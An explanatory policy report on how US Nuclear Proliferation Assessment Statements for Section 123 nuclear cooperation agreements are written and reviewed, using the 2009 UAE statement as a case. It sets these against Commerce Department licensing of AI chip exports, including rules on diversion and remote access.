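# Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statements and a possible counterpart for AI chip deals

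## Nuclear cooperation agreements and AI chip licences

When the US agrees to supply another country with nuclear reactors or fuel, the agreement goes to Congress with a written State Department assessment of how well its terms guard against the spread of nuclear weapons. Should a very large export of artificial intelligence (AI) chips go to Congress with a similar assessment?

A Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement accompanies each civil nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States negotiates under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress tightened considerably in 1978. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses AI chip exports, has built up its controls on those chips only since October 2022.

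### What a Section 123 agreement authorises

Nuclear cooperation agreements are usually called 123 agreements, after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States may not undertake significant civil nuclear cooperation with a country until such an agreement is in force. The Commerce Department's guide *123 Agreements* lists what counts as significant: power and research reactors, nuclear material for use as fuel, and four major reactor components (pressure vessels, machines for loading and unloading fuel, control rod drive units and primary coolant pumps).

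The United States has more than 20 nuclear cooperation agreements with individual partners, as well as agreements with the European Atomic Energy Community and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects nuclear activities. Most run for 30 years.

*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), describes a nuclear cooperation agreement as setting the terms for cooperation that may never take place. Each export of nuclear material or equipment still needs its own licence or other authorisation. For a reactor or its fuel, the exporter applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which checks, among other things, that inspectors will have access to the exported items, that the recipient will protect them physically, and that it will not pass them on without US approval. If the NRC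 finds that an export does not meet the legal criteria, the President can still authorise it by executive order. The order then goes to Congress for 60 days.

Some nuclear trade needs no Section 123 agreement. The Secretary of Energy can authorise companies to share unclassified reactor designs or train foreign operators, and the Commerce Department licenses goods that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

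### Safeguards and the nine criteria

The law lists nine criteria for an agreement, and they rest on a few technical ideas.

**Safeguards** are accounting and inspection measures, carried out mainly by the IAEA, meant to detect the use of nuclear material for weapons. They can apply to a single supplied item, such as one reactor and its fuel. Comprehensive safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, whoever supplied it.

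**Enrichment** raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. A plant built to enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons.

**Reprocessing** is the chemical treatment of used reactor fuel to separate out its plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb.

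In plain words, the nine criteria are:

1. Safeguards stay on everything supplied, and on nuclear material made with it, for as long as the partner controls it, even if the agreement ends.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons keeps all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards.
3. The partner uses nothing supplied, and no nuclear material made with it, for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for any other military purpose.
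4. The United States can demand the return of what it supplied, and of nuclear material made with it, if the partner detonates a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
5. The partner does not pass supplied items, or nuclear material made with them, to unauthorised people or beyond its own control without US consent.
6. The partner gives the nuclear material adequate physical security.
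7. The partner obtains US approval before it enriches or reprocesses the material, or alters certain sensitive materials in other ways.
8. The partner stores plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20% only in places that the United States has approved in advance.
9. All these conditions extend to nuclear material and facilities that the partner produces with sensitive nuclear technology supplied under the agreement, meaning unpublished know-how for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants.

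Criteria 2 and 4 do not bind the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. These include China and Russia, which both have nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States.

Criterion 7 still allows a partner to enrich or reprocess if none of the material or facilities involved came from the agreement, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, points out. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) went further in 2009 and gave up both activities on its own territory, a commitment known as the "gold standard". The Atomic Energy Act does not require this, and the Obama administration decided in 2013 not to insist on it with every partner.

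The nine also do not include the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that a country may sign with the IAEA. Under comprehensive safeguards alone, inspectors are in practice confined to the facilities and activities that a government has declared. The Additional Protocol lets them ask for more information and visit more places, which improves the chance of finding a secret programme. According to Kerr and Nikitin, 160 countries had signed one as of September 2026, and 146 had brought it into force. Among countries with active Section 123 agreements, only Argentina and Brazil had not signed.

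The defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2020 bars the President from sending Congress a proliferation assessment for an agreement with a government that is not implementing an Additional Protocol. The bar lifts 90 days after the President reports to four congressional committees on how the agreement would advance US security without contributing to the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not apply to governments that already had an agreement in effect on 19 June 2019.

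### From negotiation to entry into force

The Secretary of State negotiates the agreement with the technical help and concurrence of the Secretary of Energy. The State Department then writes the statement, which analyses whether the agreement meets the legal requirements. It also prepares a classified annex in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Both secretaries submit the agreement to the President, along with the NRC's views.

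Next, the President sends the text and the statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee and consults them for at least 30 days of continuous session. The President must also determine in writing that the agreement will promote the common defense and security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to it. The agreement then goes before Congress for a further 60 days of continuous session, which cannot begin until Congress has the statement and any annexes. After that, the agreement may enter into force unless a joint resolution disapproving it has become law.

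In practice, presidents have sent the whole package, including the determination, at the start, so the two periods run back to back for a total of 90 days. Agreements that cover only reactors of up to five thermal megawatts, and no fuel for larger ones, skip the 60-day stage and go to the two committees for 30 days instead.

Days of "continuous session" include weekends but exclude days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution. The count returns to zero when a Congress adjourns for the final time, so an agreement sent late in a two-year Congress can run out of time even if nobody objects. President Obama submitted a renewed agreement with Norway in June 2016, and Congress, worried that too few days remained, passed a separate law in December to approve it.

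Both committees must hold hearings during the 60 days and recommend approval or disapproval. If a committee has not reported the resolution within 45 days, it loses control of it and the full chamber can take it up under expedited rules. Blocking an agreement is still hard, because Congress has to enact a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Opponents of an agreement the President wants would therefore very likely need two-thirds of both chambers. Until 1985 Congress could block an agreement with a concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature.

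An agreement normally takes effect unless Congress blocks it, but if the President exempts it from any of the nine criteria, Congress must first pass a law approving it. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement now in force is exempt in this way, although Congress passed separate legislation to allow cooperation with India.

### How the United States licenses AI chips

An AI chip here means a processor that can train or run AI models and is powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) of the type that Nvidia and AMD sell for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grades them largely by "total processing performance", which multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. BIS also considers how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory. In a January 2026 rule,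 BIS said it would consider sales to China case by case for chips below certain limits, and gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

The official reason for the controls is military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, the listed dangers include the use of advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction, to coordinate cyber-espionage and to spread disinformation. (The rule refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older texts had "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order now prescribes the term.)

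Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the chips are going and who controls the buyer. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the rules before November required a licence for exports to about 40 countries. They also required one for exports anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review licence applications submitted to BIS and recommend approval, conditions or refusal. Disagreements go to committees of increasingly senior officials and can reach the President. Other parts of government also shape the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, credits the Treasury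 Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

Licensing has two recurrent problems. The first is diversion, in which an exported item reaches a user or use that the export approval did not allow. For example, a distributor might resell servers to a buyer in China, or a civilian data centre might hand its machines to a military laboratory. The November rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any of them, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements.

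Remote access is harder to fit into a system built around shipments, because the chips do not move. The user reaches them over a network from another place or country, usually by renting time on them in a data centre. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this grew in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them, and data centres in neighbouring countries expanded to serve them. The article suggests that some chips were also smuggled into China, but that there was less reason to smuggle them when renting appeared to be legal.

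The law on remote access is still changing. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (January 2026) reported that BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, that power would apply where the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use of an item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

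BIS then acted without waiting for the bill. Its November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS also says its rules have covered such arrangements since 2023. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster regard this as one of several contestable claims BIS makes about past deployments (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Further restrictions may follow. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

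### Approving a country and approving a user

A Section 123 agreement sets a framework for nuclear trade with a whole country. The partner government gives the guarantees, which cover whatever the United States later supplies under the agreement. Congress reviews the framework before anyone applies to ship a reactor under it, and the NRC decides on individual exports afterwards.

A chip licence approves particular goods for named users. The exporter applies, and the conditions fall mainly on companies. The destination helps to decide whether an exporter needs a licence, but the buyer's government does not first have to conclude an agreement like those under Section 123. Much also depends on the user. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except where the transaction involves only certain preapproved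 entities.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was closer to a worldwide framework. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms, but the Commerce Department never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Controls on nuclear and AI chip exports can both continue after delivery, though they bind different parties. Under a Section 123 agreement, the partner government must keep safeguards on supplied material for as long as it holds the material. Controls on AI chips can bind whoever has the chips at the time. A data centre that starts supplying large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company may need a new licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

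## What the unclassified statement must say

One sentence in Section 123a of the Atomic Energy Act sets out what a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement must contain. It requires the Secretary of State to give the President an unclassified statement on two subjects, marked (A) and (B). It does not require a particular length or format, or a description of the partner country.

### Clause (A) and clause (B)

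Clause (A) requires the State Department to analyse whether the text of the agreement is consistent with all the requirements of the Act, with "specific attention" to each of the nine criteria. Anyone with copies of the Act and the agreement could repeat the analysis.

Clause (B) requires the department to address "the adequacy of the safeguards and other control mechanisms and the peaceful use assurances" in the agreement. Peaceful-use assurances are the partner's promises under criterion 3. The clause does not define "other control mechanisms", but the obvious candidates are US consent rights, physical security and the right to demand supplied items back.

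Under clause (B), the statement must assess whether the agreement's controls and assurances are adequate to "ensure" that no assistance given under it furthers a military or nuclear explosive purpose. That is a demanding standard, because no written promise can rule out that a government will break it. The clause covers only assistance given under the agreement, so the statement could still have been right about clause (B) even if a partner made weapons material in a secret plant without using American supplies.

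Congress added clause (A) in July 1985. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the law had previously required only the assessment of adequacy. An author could therefore declare the safeguards adequate without comparing the agreement with any of the nine criteria. The 1985 law also created the 30-day consultation with the two foreign affairs committees on whether the agreement's terms meet the Act, and clause (A) gives the committees a written answer to start from.

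### The 2009 statement on the United Arab Emirates

The statement on the UAE shows how the State Department handles both clauses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) contains the full statement, the agreement and the President's message to Congress. The two governments signed an earlier version of the agreement on 15 January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to add an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing in the UAE. President Obama sent the new version to Congress on 21 May.

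The statement runs to 19 pages. After a short introduction it has five parts, with these headings and approximate lengths:

1. Nuclear program and policies of the United Arab Emirates (four pages)
2. Nature and scope of the cooperation contemplated by the proposed agreement (three pages)
3. Advance, long-term ("programmatic") consent (three pages)
4. Substantive conditions (six pages)
5. Conclusion (one page)

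The first part draws heavily on a policy paper that the UAE government published in 2008. The country had not yet committed to building a nuclear power plant. It had no fuel cycle (facilities for making or processing reactor fuel) and, in the department's words, "virtually no indigenous science and technology base in the nuclear area". It had hired an American firm, CH2M Hill, to manage the programme, and expected a foreign consortium to build, operate and partly own the first plants. The law to create an independent nuclear regulator was still a draft.

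The department also listed the treaties the UAE had joined, beginning with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, and pointed out a gap in its safeguards. The UAE had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but it also had a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed safeguards rules for countries with very little nuclear material. It had not yet brought an Additional Protocol into force. Under the US-UAE agreement, the United States could not license nuclear exports until the UAE had ended the Small Quantities Protocol and brought the Additional Protocol into force. No earlier US agreement had made the Additional Protocol a condition of export licensing.

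Export controls take up two short paragraphs. The UAE had said it would follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their export rules. It had also passed a law in 2007 controlling a list of goods, including nuclear materials and technology. The department did not say how many officials enforced this law, whether they had stopped any shipments, or whether anyone had been prosecuted.

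The statement does not mention Iran or name any other country of proliferation concern. The omission is conspicuous because the UAE's trade with Iran was part of the public debate at the time. Stein (2009), then a research assistant at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote of lingering concerns over the UAE's lax export controls and its relationship with Iran, although he thought Congress was unlikely to vote against the agreement. Obama's message referred Congress to a separate classified annex for more on the UAE's policies and practices, but someone who read only the public statement would not have known that Iran was a concern.

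In later cases, Congress has received a separate intelligence addendum on the partner's export controls and its dealings with countries of proliferation concern. The presidential messages on Vietnam (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation*, 2014) and Thailand (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation*, 2025) both mention one.

### How the department checked the nine criteria

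The fourth part of the UAE statement matches each criterion, in order, to one or more articles of the agreement. The table below lists the matches.

| Requirement in Section 123a | Article of the UAE agreement | The statement's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards stay on supplied items, even if the agreement ends | 10 and 17 | Met. Article 10 applies the UAE's safeguards agreement with the IAEA and provides for back-up safeguards if the IAEA stops applying its own. Article 17 keeps these duties alive after the agreement ends. |
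| 2. IAEA safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear activities | 10(1) | Met. The department gives no further argument. |
| 3. No nuclear explosive or military use | 9 | Met. The agreement needs no guarantee for sensitive nuclear technology, because Article 3(3) bars its transfer. |
| 4. The United States can demand the return of supplied items | 13 | Met. The right also applies if the UAE materially violates certain other articles, including the ban on enrichment. |
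| 5. No transfer to others without US consent | 5(2) | Met. The agreement needs no consent right over secret nuclear weapons and materials data ("Restricted Data"), because it bars their transfer. |
| 6. Adequate physical security | 8 | Met. The department gives no further argument. |
| 7. US approval before enrichment, reprocessing or similar changes | 6 | Met. Article 7 goes further and bars enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the UAE. |
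| 8. US approval of storage sites for plutonium and other weapons-usable material | 5(1) | Met. The department gives no further argument. |
| 9. The same conditions apply to anything made with sensitive nuclear technology | 3(3) and 4(1) | Not relevant, because the agreement does not allow transfers of this technology or of sensitive facilities. |

Most of these findings are easy to verify. The physical security article, for example, requires protection at least equal to the IAEA's published recommendations, which is plainly the kind of guarantee criterion 6 requires. The finding does not cover the UAE's guards or facilities, and clause (A) does not require it to.

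Some of the checking involves judgement. Criterion 3 rules out "any other military purpose", but Article 9 of the agreement makes an exception for electricity that reaches a military base through a power network. The exception is practical, since a reactor feeding a national grid supplies everyone connected to the grid. The department found the criterion met without mentioning the exception.

The department gave more attention to a rule called proportionality, which sets how much of the plutonium made in a reactor falls under US consent rights. If the UAE ran a reactor from another supplier and a quarter of the reactor's fuel came from the United States, US consent rights would cover the storage, transfer and reprocessing of a quarter of the plutonium produced. If the reactor itself were American, those rights would cover all of the plutonium.

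The Act does not mention shares. Criterion 7 covers material "used in or produced through the use of any material" supplied, which someone could read as including all the plutonium in both cases. The department replied that it had consistently read the Act as allowing proportionality, that every agreement negotiated since 1978 had a similar provision, and that it knew of no legislative history to the contrary. This legal argument from past practice may well be right, but it goes beyond comparing one text with another.

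The department also checked the agreement against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which tightened nuclear export rules. The Act requires the partners to consult on the international environmental effects of their cooperation, and the department found this requirement in Article 14(3) of the agreement.

### Legal checking and forecasting

A statement therefore has to cover both a legal question, whether the text contains a guarantee, and a forecasting question, whether the guarantee will hold.

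The UAE statement has a clear example of each. On criterion 3, the department wrote that the requirement "is met by Article 9 of the proposed Agreement". In its conclusion, it found that the safeguards, controls and assurances "are adequate to ensure that any assistance furnished thereunder will not be used" for military or explosive purposes. A reader can check the first claim in a few minutes, but can check the second only against the UAE's conduct over the decades it holds American nuclear material.

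The department spent about six pages on whether the agreement met legal requirements, but stated its finding of adequacy in one sentence, in a list of four conclusions. It based that finding on the analysis in the statement and "all pertinent information of which it is aware". That information could include classified material, so readers cannot tell how much of the judgement depends on evidence missing from the public text.

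Other parts of the statement give reasons for confidence. The UAE had little nuclear expertise and had renounced the two technologies that most directly yield weapons material. The agreement also allowed it to send spent fuel abroad. The department saw an advantage in moving that fuel out of the Middle East, partly because more experienced countries would then guard it. But in its conclusion, the department did not connect these points to the finding of adequacy or say which mattered most. It also did not estimate how likely a violation was, how quickly inspectors would notice one, or how a change of government or a regional crisis might affect the UAE's commitments.

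One provision in particular could affect how long those commitments lasted. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it might give to any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour such as Saudi Arabia received better terms, the UAE could ask for consultations on amending its own agreement. The department described this provision in the second part of the statement but did not consider what it might mean for the ban on enrichment.

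Good drafting can reduce the need for forecasting. The department did not have to predict whether the UAE would adopt the Additional Protocol, because no licensed nuclear exports could begin until it had. A new government could have changed the UAE's policy of not enriching uranium, but Article 7 made that policy a legal obligation, and a material violation would allow the United States to end cooperation and demand its supplies back. It was still uncertain whether the United States would use those rights and whether the UAE would comply.

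Some of the forecasting can also wait until export licensing. In its letter to the President, the NRC recommended approval but noted that the UAE was at an early stage in building the legal, regulatory and technical base for nuclear power. The NRC would still have to license each export.

The agreements with Vietnam and Thailand show why a legal check alone reveals little about risk. Vietnam made a political commitment not to seek enrichment or reprocessing and accepted a binding duty not to enrich or reprocess American material without US consent. Thailand affirmed its intention to buy fuel services on the international market. Neither made a binding renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing, as the UAE did. Yet the presidential message on each agreement stated that it met the legal requirements, and criterion 7 requires only US approval over material connected with the agreement. Both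 a renunciation and a consent right satisfy that criterion, so any difference in risk between them has to appear in the assessment under clause (B).

The UAE was probably an easier case than most. It had offered stronger guarantees than the law required, and it had no nuclear facilities that could be misused. That may help explain why the department was so brief about adequacy. A brief finding would be harder to accept if the country wanted to enrich its own uranium.

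### When a later arrangement needs its own statement

The statement on a Section 123 agreement is written before any trade under the agreement begins. Over the following decades, the two governments will make further decisions, such as whether the partner may reprocess its spent fuel or send it to a third country. Section 131 of the Act calls many of these decisions "subsequent arrangements". They include contracts to supply nuclear material, approvals to transfer it, and arrangements for physical security, safeguards or the storage of spent fuel.

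Most subsequent arrangements do not need a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement. The Secretary of Energy handles them, with the agreement of the Secretary of State and after consulting the Defense Department and the NRC. The Energy Department publishes a notice and a written finding that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", and the arrangement can take effect 15 days later.

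Under Section 131 in the U.S. Code, a statement is compulsory if the Department of State, Energy or Defense, or the NRC, thinks that the arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation". The State Department then has to write the statement, in consultation with whichever body raised the concern. Before Congress changed the law in 1998, only the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made this decision, and the law provided that he "may", rather than "shall", prepare a statement if he saw such a risk.

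The threshold is a matter of opinion, and the law does not define "significantly" or require any of the four to explain why an arrangement falls below the threshold. When there is no statement, the public has only the short notice and the finding.

A statement under Section 131 must assess whether the safeguards and controls are adequate and how the peaceful-use promises in the original agreement apply to the new arrangement. It does not have to check the arrangement against the nine criteria, and neither did the statements that the law required for agreements before 1985.

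If the State Department intends to write a statement, it must tell the Energy Department and finish the statement within 60 days of receiving the proposed arrangement. During this time the Secretary of Energy may not enter into the arrangement. If the 60 days pass without a statement, the Energy Department may publish its notice, so a late statement cannot delay the arrangement indefinitely.

The President can waive the 60-day limit if the Secretary of State asks, but must notify the two foreign affairs committees and give reasons. Since the request must come from the department writing the statement, the waiver looks like a way to give it more time.

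Before approving the reprocessing of American-supplied material, or its transfer to a third country for reprocessing, the Secretary of Energy must report the reasons to the two committees and wait for 15 days of continuous session. This requirement applies whether or not there is a statement.

A stricter test applies to reprocessing at plants with no record of handling power reactor fuel before March 1978, and to sending more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons. The Secretaries of State and Energy must both judge that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the country could make a bomb. Their judgment is also a forecast, but unlike clause (B) of Section 123a, this test specifies the event to worry about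 and the time needed to respond.

Governments can also settle such questions in the original agreement, as the United States and the UAE did. The UAE may send spent fuel to France or the United Kingdom for storage or reprocessing if it keeps records, notifies the United States of each shipment and confirms that the fuel will be subject to the US agreement with the European Atomic Energy Community. Any recovered plutonium can return to the UAE only with further US consent. The State Department modelled these terms on a 1984 arrangement with Norway.

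The department acknowledged that this consent would have been a subsequent arrangement if the two governments had agreed to it separately. It argued that including the consent in the main agreement meant closer scrutiny, because the President had to approve it personally and Congress had up to 90 days, instead of 15, to review it.

The disadvantage is that the scrutiny came early. The UAE had not yet decided to build a reactor, and according to the department, fuel normally spends at least five years in use and storage before anyone reprocesses it. The agreement lets either government withdraw the consent later, for example if it finds that continuing would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. However, neither withdrawing the consent nor letting it stand would require a new statement.

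## Who writes the statement and what the classified annexes add

The State Department writes both the public statement and its classified annexes for an agreement it has negotiated itself. Several other bodies review the drafts, but of these only the Energy Department has a legal right to withhold its consent.

### From first draft to Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Agreement* (2009) traced one set of documents, for a proposed agreement with Russia, through the process in 2008:

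- **16 January:** State gave the NRC the unclassified statement.
- **31 January:** State's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation released a first draft of the annex for intelligence review. The draft went through State's own intelligence bureau to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. ODNI forwarded it to five of them.
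- **4 March:** ODNI returned the agencies' comments.
- **19 March:** The NRC received a draft of the annex, and its staff commented two days later. A revised version followed on 8 April.
- **29 April:** The NRC's commissioners voted unanimously to recommend approval, although they had not seen the final annex.
- **13 May:** President Bush sent the agreement to Congress.

The NRC later wrote its own procedures for these votes. According to GAO's *2010 Resubmission of the U.S.-Russia Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2010), six NRC offices now contribute to an analysis of the agreement before the commissioners vote, and staff check with the State Department that their copies match those going to the President.

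State adopted written procedures for the whole process in August 2010. Reviewers can expect to have three to four weeks with the drafts, unless the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, sets a different deadline. After receiving their comments, State sends the documents to the Secretary of Energy for formal concurrence.

The reviewers have very different powers:

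| Body | Its part | Can it stop the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Negotiates the agreement and writes the statement and annexes | Yes. The Secretary of State must submit the agreement to the President. |
| Energy Department | Gives technical help. Its Secretary must concur in the agreement and submit it jointly with the Secretary of State. | Yes, by withholding concurrence. |
| NRC | Votes on a recommendation, which goes to the President in a separate letter | No. It can later refuse an export licence, but the President can override the refusal. |
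| ODNI and the intelligence agencies | Comment on the statement and annexes | No. The law requires State to consult the Director on the annex, but not to obtain consent. |
| Defense Department | Reviews all the documents | No. It takes part by custom. |

The Department of Energy has legal power over the agreement but not over the wording of the statement, though in practice the State Department seeks its concurrence on both. The Secretary of State may not give even the President a statement on an agreement with a government that lacks an Additional Protocol, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations*.

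Section 123 does not require State to consult the Defense Department. State officials told GAO that they do so because Defense is part of the national security community and may have interests at stake. The U.S. Code's *Reports by departments and agencies* does require that the Secretary of Defense have timely access to proliferation information held by State or Energy. If either foreign affairs committee asks, Defense must also give its view on whether the agreement's controls are an adequate framework for exports.

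The statement does not have to record dissent, so a committee that suspects a disagreement may need to question State, Energy and the NRC separately. It can do so because all three have the same duty to answer the committees. Defense had asked for a way to settle differences between agencies, but State's 2010 procedures did not include one.

The President can approve an agreement weeks before Congress sees the documents. In the Saudi case, President Trump signed the determination on 16 July 2026 and sent the documents to Congress in a letter dated 24 August, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours stricter controls. The two governments signed the agreement between those dates. Congress could then still block it or attach conditions to exports, but a weakness in the signed text would have been awkward to repair.

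### Why State became the author

Until the late 1990s, the law required the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a body separate from the State Department, to write the statement. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, State also had to consult him during the negotiations, and the President received his recommendation alongside those of State, Energy and the NRC. The two foreign affairs committees could also ask the agency for its views.

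An October 1998 law removed all these functions from the agency and made the Secretary of State the author of the statement. The change took effect on 1 April 1999 or when the agency closed, whichever came first.

The argument that this weakened the statement is that officials who have spent years negotiating an agreement want it to succeed, and their department usually has other business with the partner. To find the controls inadequate, they would have to tell the President that their own work had failed. A separate agency would have less to lose by reporting that. The President also lost a recommendation from an official whose main concern was arms control.

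The old separation, however, was only partial. State consulted the director during the negotiations, so he was judging terms he had had a chance to influence, and he served the same President who wanted the agreement. Negotiators also know what the partner refused and why a clause is worded as it is, which helps in assessing whether the controls will work. Even an independent author could face pressure from the White House. In 2010, Defense officials told GAO they thought the administration had already decided to go ahead while they were still reviewing the documents.

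The 1998 law also gave the intelligence agencies a formal part in every statement by making the classified annex compulsory. This offsets some of the loss, but the agencies only comment on drafts and do not write the finding that safeguards are adequate. State's 2010 procedures did not guarantee that they would see the final text.

Independence probably matters little for the legal check under clause (A), which outsiders can repeat. It matters much more for the judgement of adequacy under clause (B), because some of the evidence is secret.

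### What the annexes contain

In 1998, Congress added a sentence to Section 123a of the Atomic Energy Act that requires every statement under the Act, including any on a subsequent arrangement, to come with a classified annex "summarizing relevant classified information". The annex must be prepared in consultation with the head of US intelligence. The sentence still names the Director of Central Intelligence, but the Director of National Intelligence took over that role after a 2004 reform.

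The law sets no length, list of topics or level of classification for the annex, and does not require it to include a judgement on whether the partner wants nuclear weapons. Congress's 60-day review cannot begin without the annex, but the committees' first 30 days of consultation legally require only the agreement and the unclassified statement.

The annexes are secret, but GAO's audits give some idea of their value. The Russian annex, for example, informed a regulator as well as Congress. While reviewing it in 2008, NRC officials learned of sensitive proliferation issues that nobody had told them about. They were concerned because the NRC would need such information in time for its later decisions on export licences for Russia.

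Section 123 refers to "any annexes", so one agreement can have more than one. The Russian agreement had a single annex in 2008, classified as top secret and as sensitive compartmented information, a label that generally covers intelligence sources, methods and activities and restricts access further than "top secret" alone. When President Obama resubmitted the agreement in 2010, the State Department prepared a similar annex at the same level and a new one classified only as secret.

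GAO read both 2010 annexes, one secret and one top secret, and found that they covered different topics. It also found that the top-secret annex had changed little since 2008.

One likely reason for having two annexes is that more people hold a secret clearance than one for compartmented intelligence, so a subject that does not depend on sensitive sources can reach more readers in a separate annex. In 2008, when everything was in one highly classified annex, the State Department had to send it to different agencies at different times while it validated security clearances.

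The disadvantage is that a reader cleared only for the secret annex sees part of the evidence and may not know what the rest is about. Reviewers can also wrongly assume that the two annexes overlap. Officials in the Energy Department's intelligence office said this was one reason the office did not review the secret annex in 2010.

### Who in Congress may read them

Section 123 requires the President to submit the annexes to "the Congress" but does not specify which members may read them. The two foreign affairs committees are the natural first readers, since they have to make a recommendation. They also receive the classified parts of reports required by the 1978 non-proliferation law.

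Access also depends on each chamber's rules. Members of Congress do not need security clearances because their office gives them access, but House members must first take an oath not to disclose classified information. Congressional staff need both a clearance at the right level and a reason to see the document. Dividing the material between two annexes therefore affects staff more than members.

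A member of Congress who has read an annex can say how they will vote and argue from the public statement, but may not reveal the annex's contents. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection after reading from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing in 1971. Either chamber can still discipline its own members for a disclosure.

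Members who want a public debate therefore usually ask the administration to release the classified material. Senators from both parties did this in September 2026 (Benari, 2026, *US senators demand Trump release classified Saudi nuclear deal documents*).

### What secrecy costs and what it protects

Whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on what the partner intends. Inspections that are good enough for a government with no interest in weapons may not be good enough for one that wants to keep the option open, since it might one day expel the inspectors. If the evidence about intentions is in the classified annex, readers of the public statement see the conclusion without the evidence they would most want to question. Outside experts cannot challenge that evidence, and the members of Congress who can are not allowed to quote it.

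The public may also assume that the whole government shares State's confidence. Israel National News' *US intelligence*, relaying a Washington Post report, said that in the classified Saudi documents the intelligence agencies judged that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out nuclear weapons, while State's assessment was more optimistic. The public learned of this disagreement only because officials spoke anonymously.

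A public statement can still discuss intentions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Saudi statement mentions the crown prince's remarks about matching an Iranian bomb. But those remarks were already public, and they did not show how seriously the intelligence agencies took the threat.

GAO auditors compared the draft and final versions of the 2008 Russian annex and reported, without revealing the contents, that the differences went beyond editing. The public can learn from such audits whether agencies reviewed the right documents, but not whether the judgement in those documents was sound.

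Unlike a classified annex, which withholds evidence about the partner, a secret side letter to an agreement can withhold terms that the partner has accepted. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), described two such letters in the Saudi package as an obstacle to public scrutiny. If the letters contain conditions on enrichment, as the Arms Control Association thinks likely, outsiders cannot repeat even the legal check with confidence. Protecting intelligence sources is a weak reason for keeping such terms secret, since the partner already knows them.

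Without an annex, State would have to publish the intelligence or leave it out. Publishing it could expose how the agencies obtained it, and would show the partner an official American estimate of its intentions just as the two governments were trying to start cooperating. The agencies would probably respond by contributing only vague material.

Before 1998, the law allowed the President to leave out the intelligence, so Congress might have only the public text and whatever briefings members thought to request when it assessed an agreement. The President must now send a summary of the intelligence, so members do not need to know in advance what to ask for.

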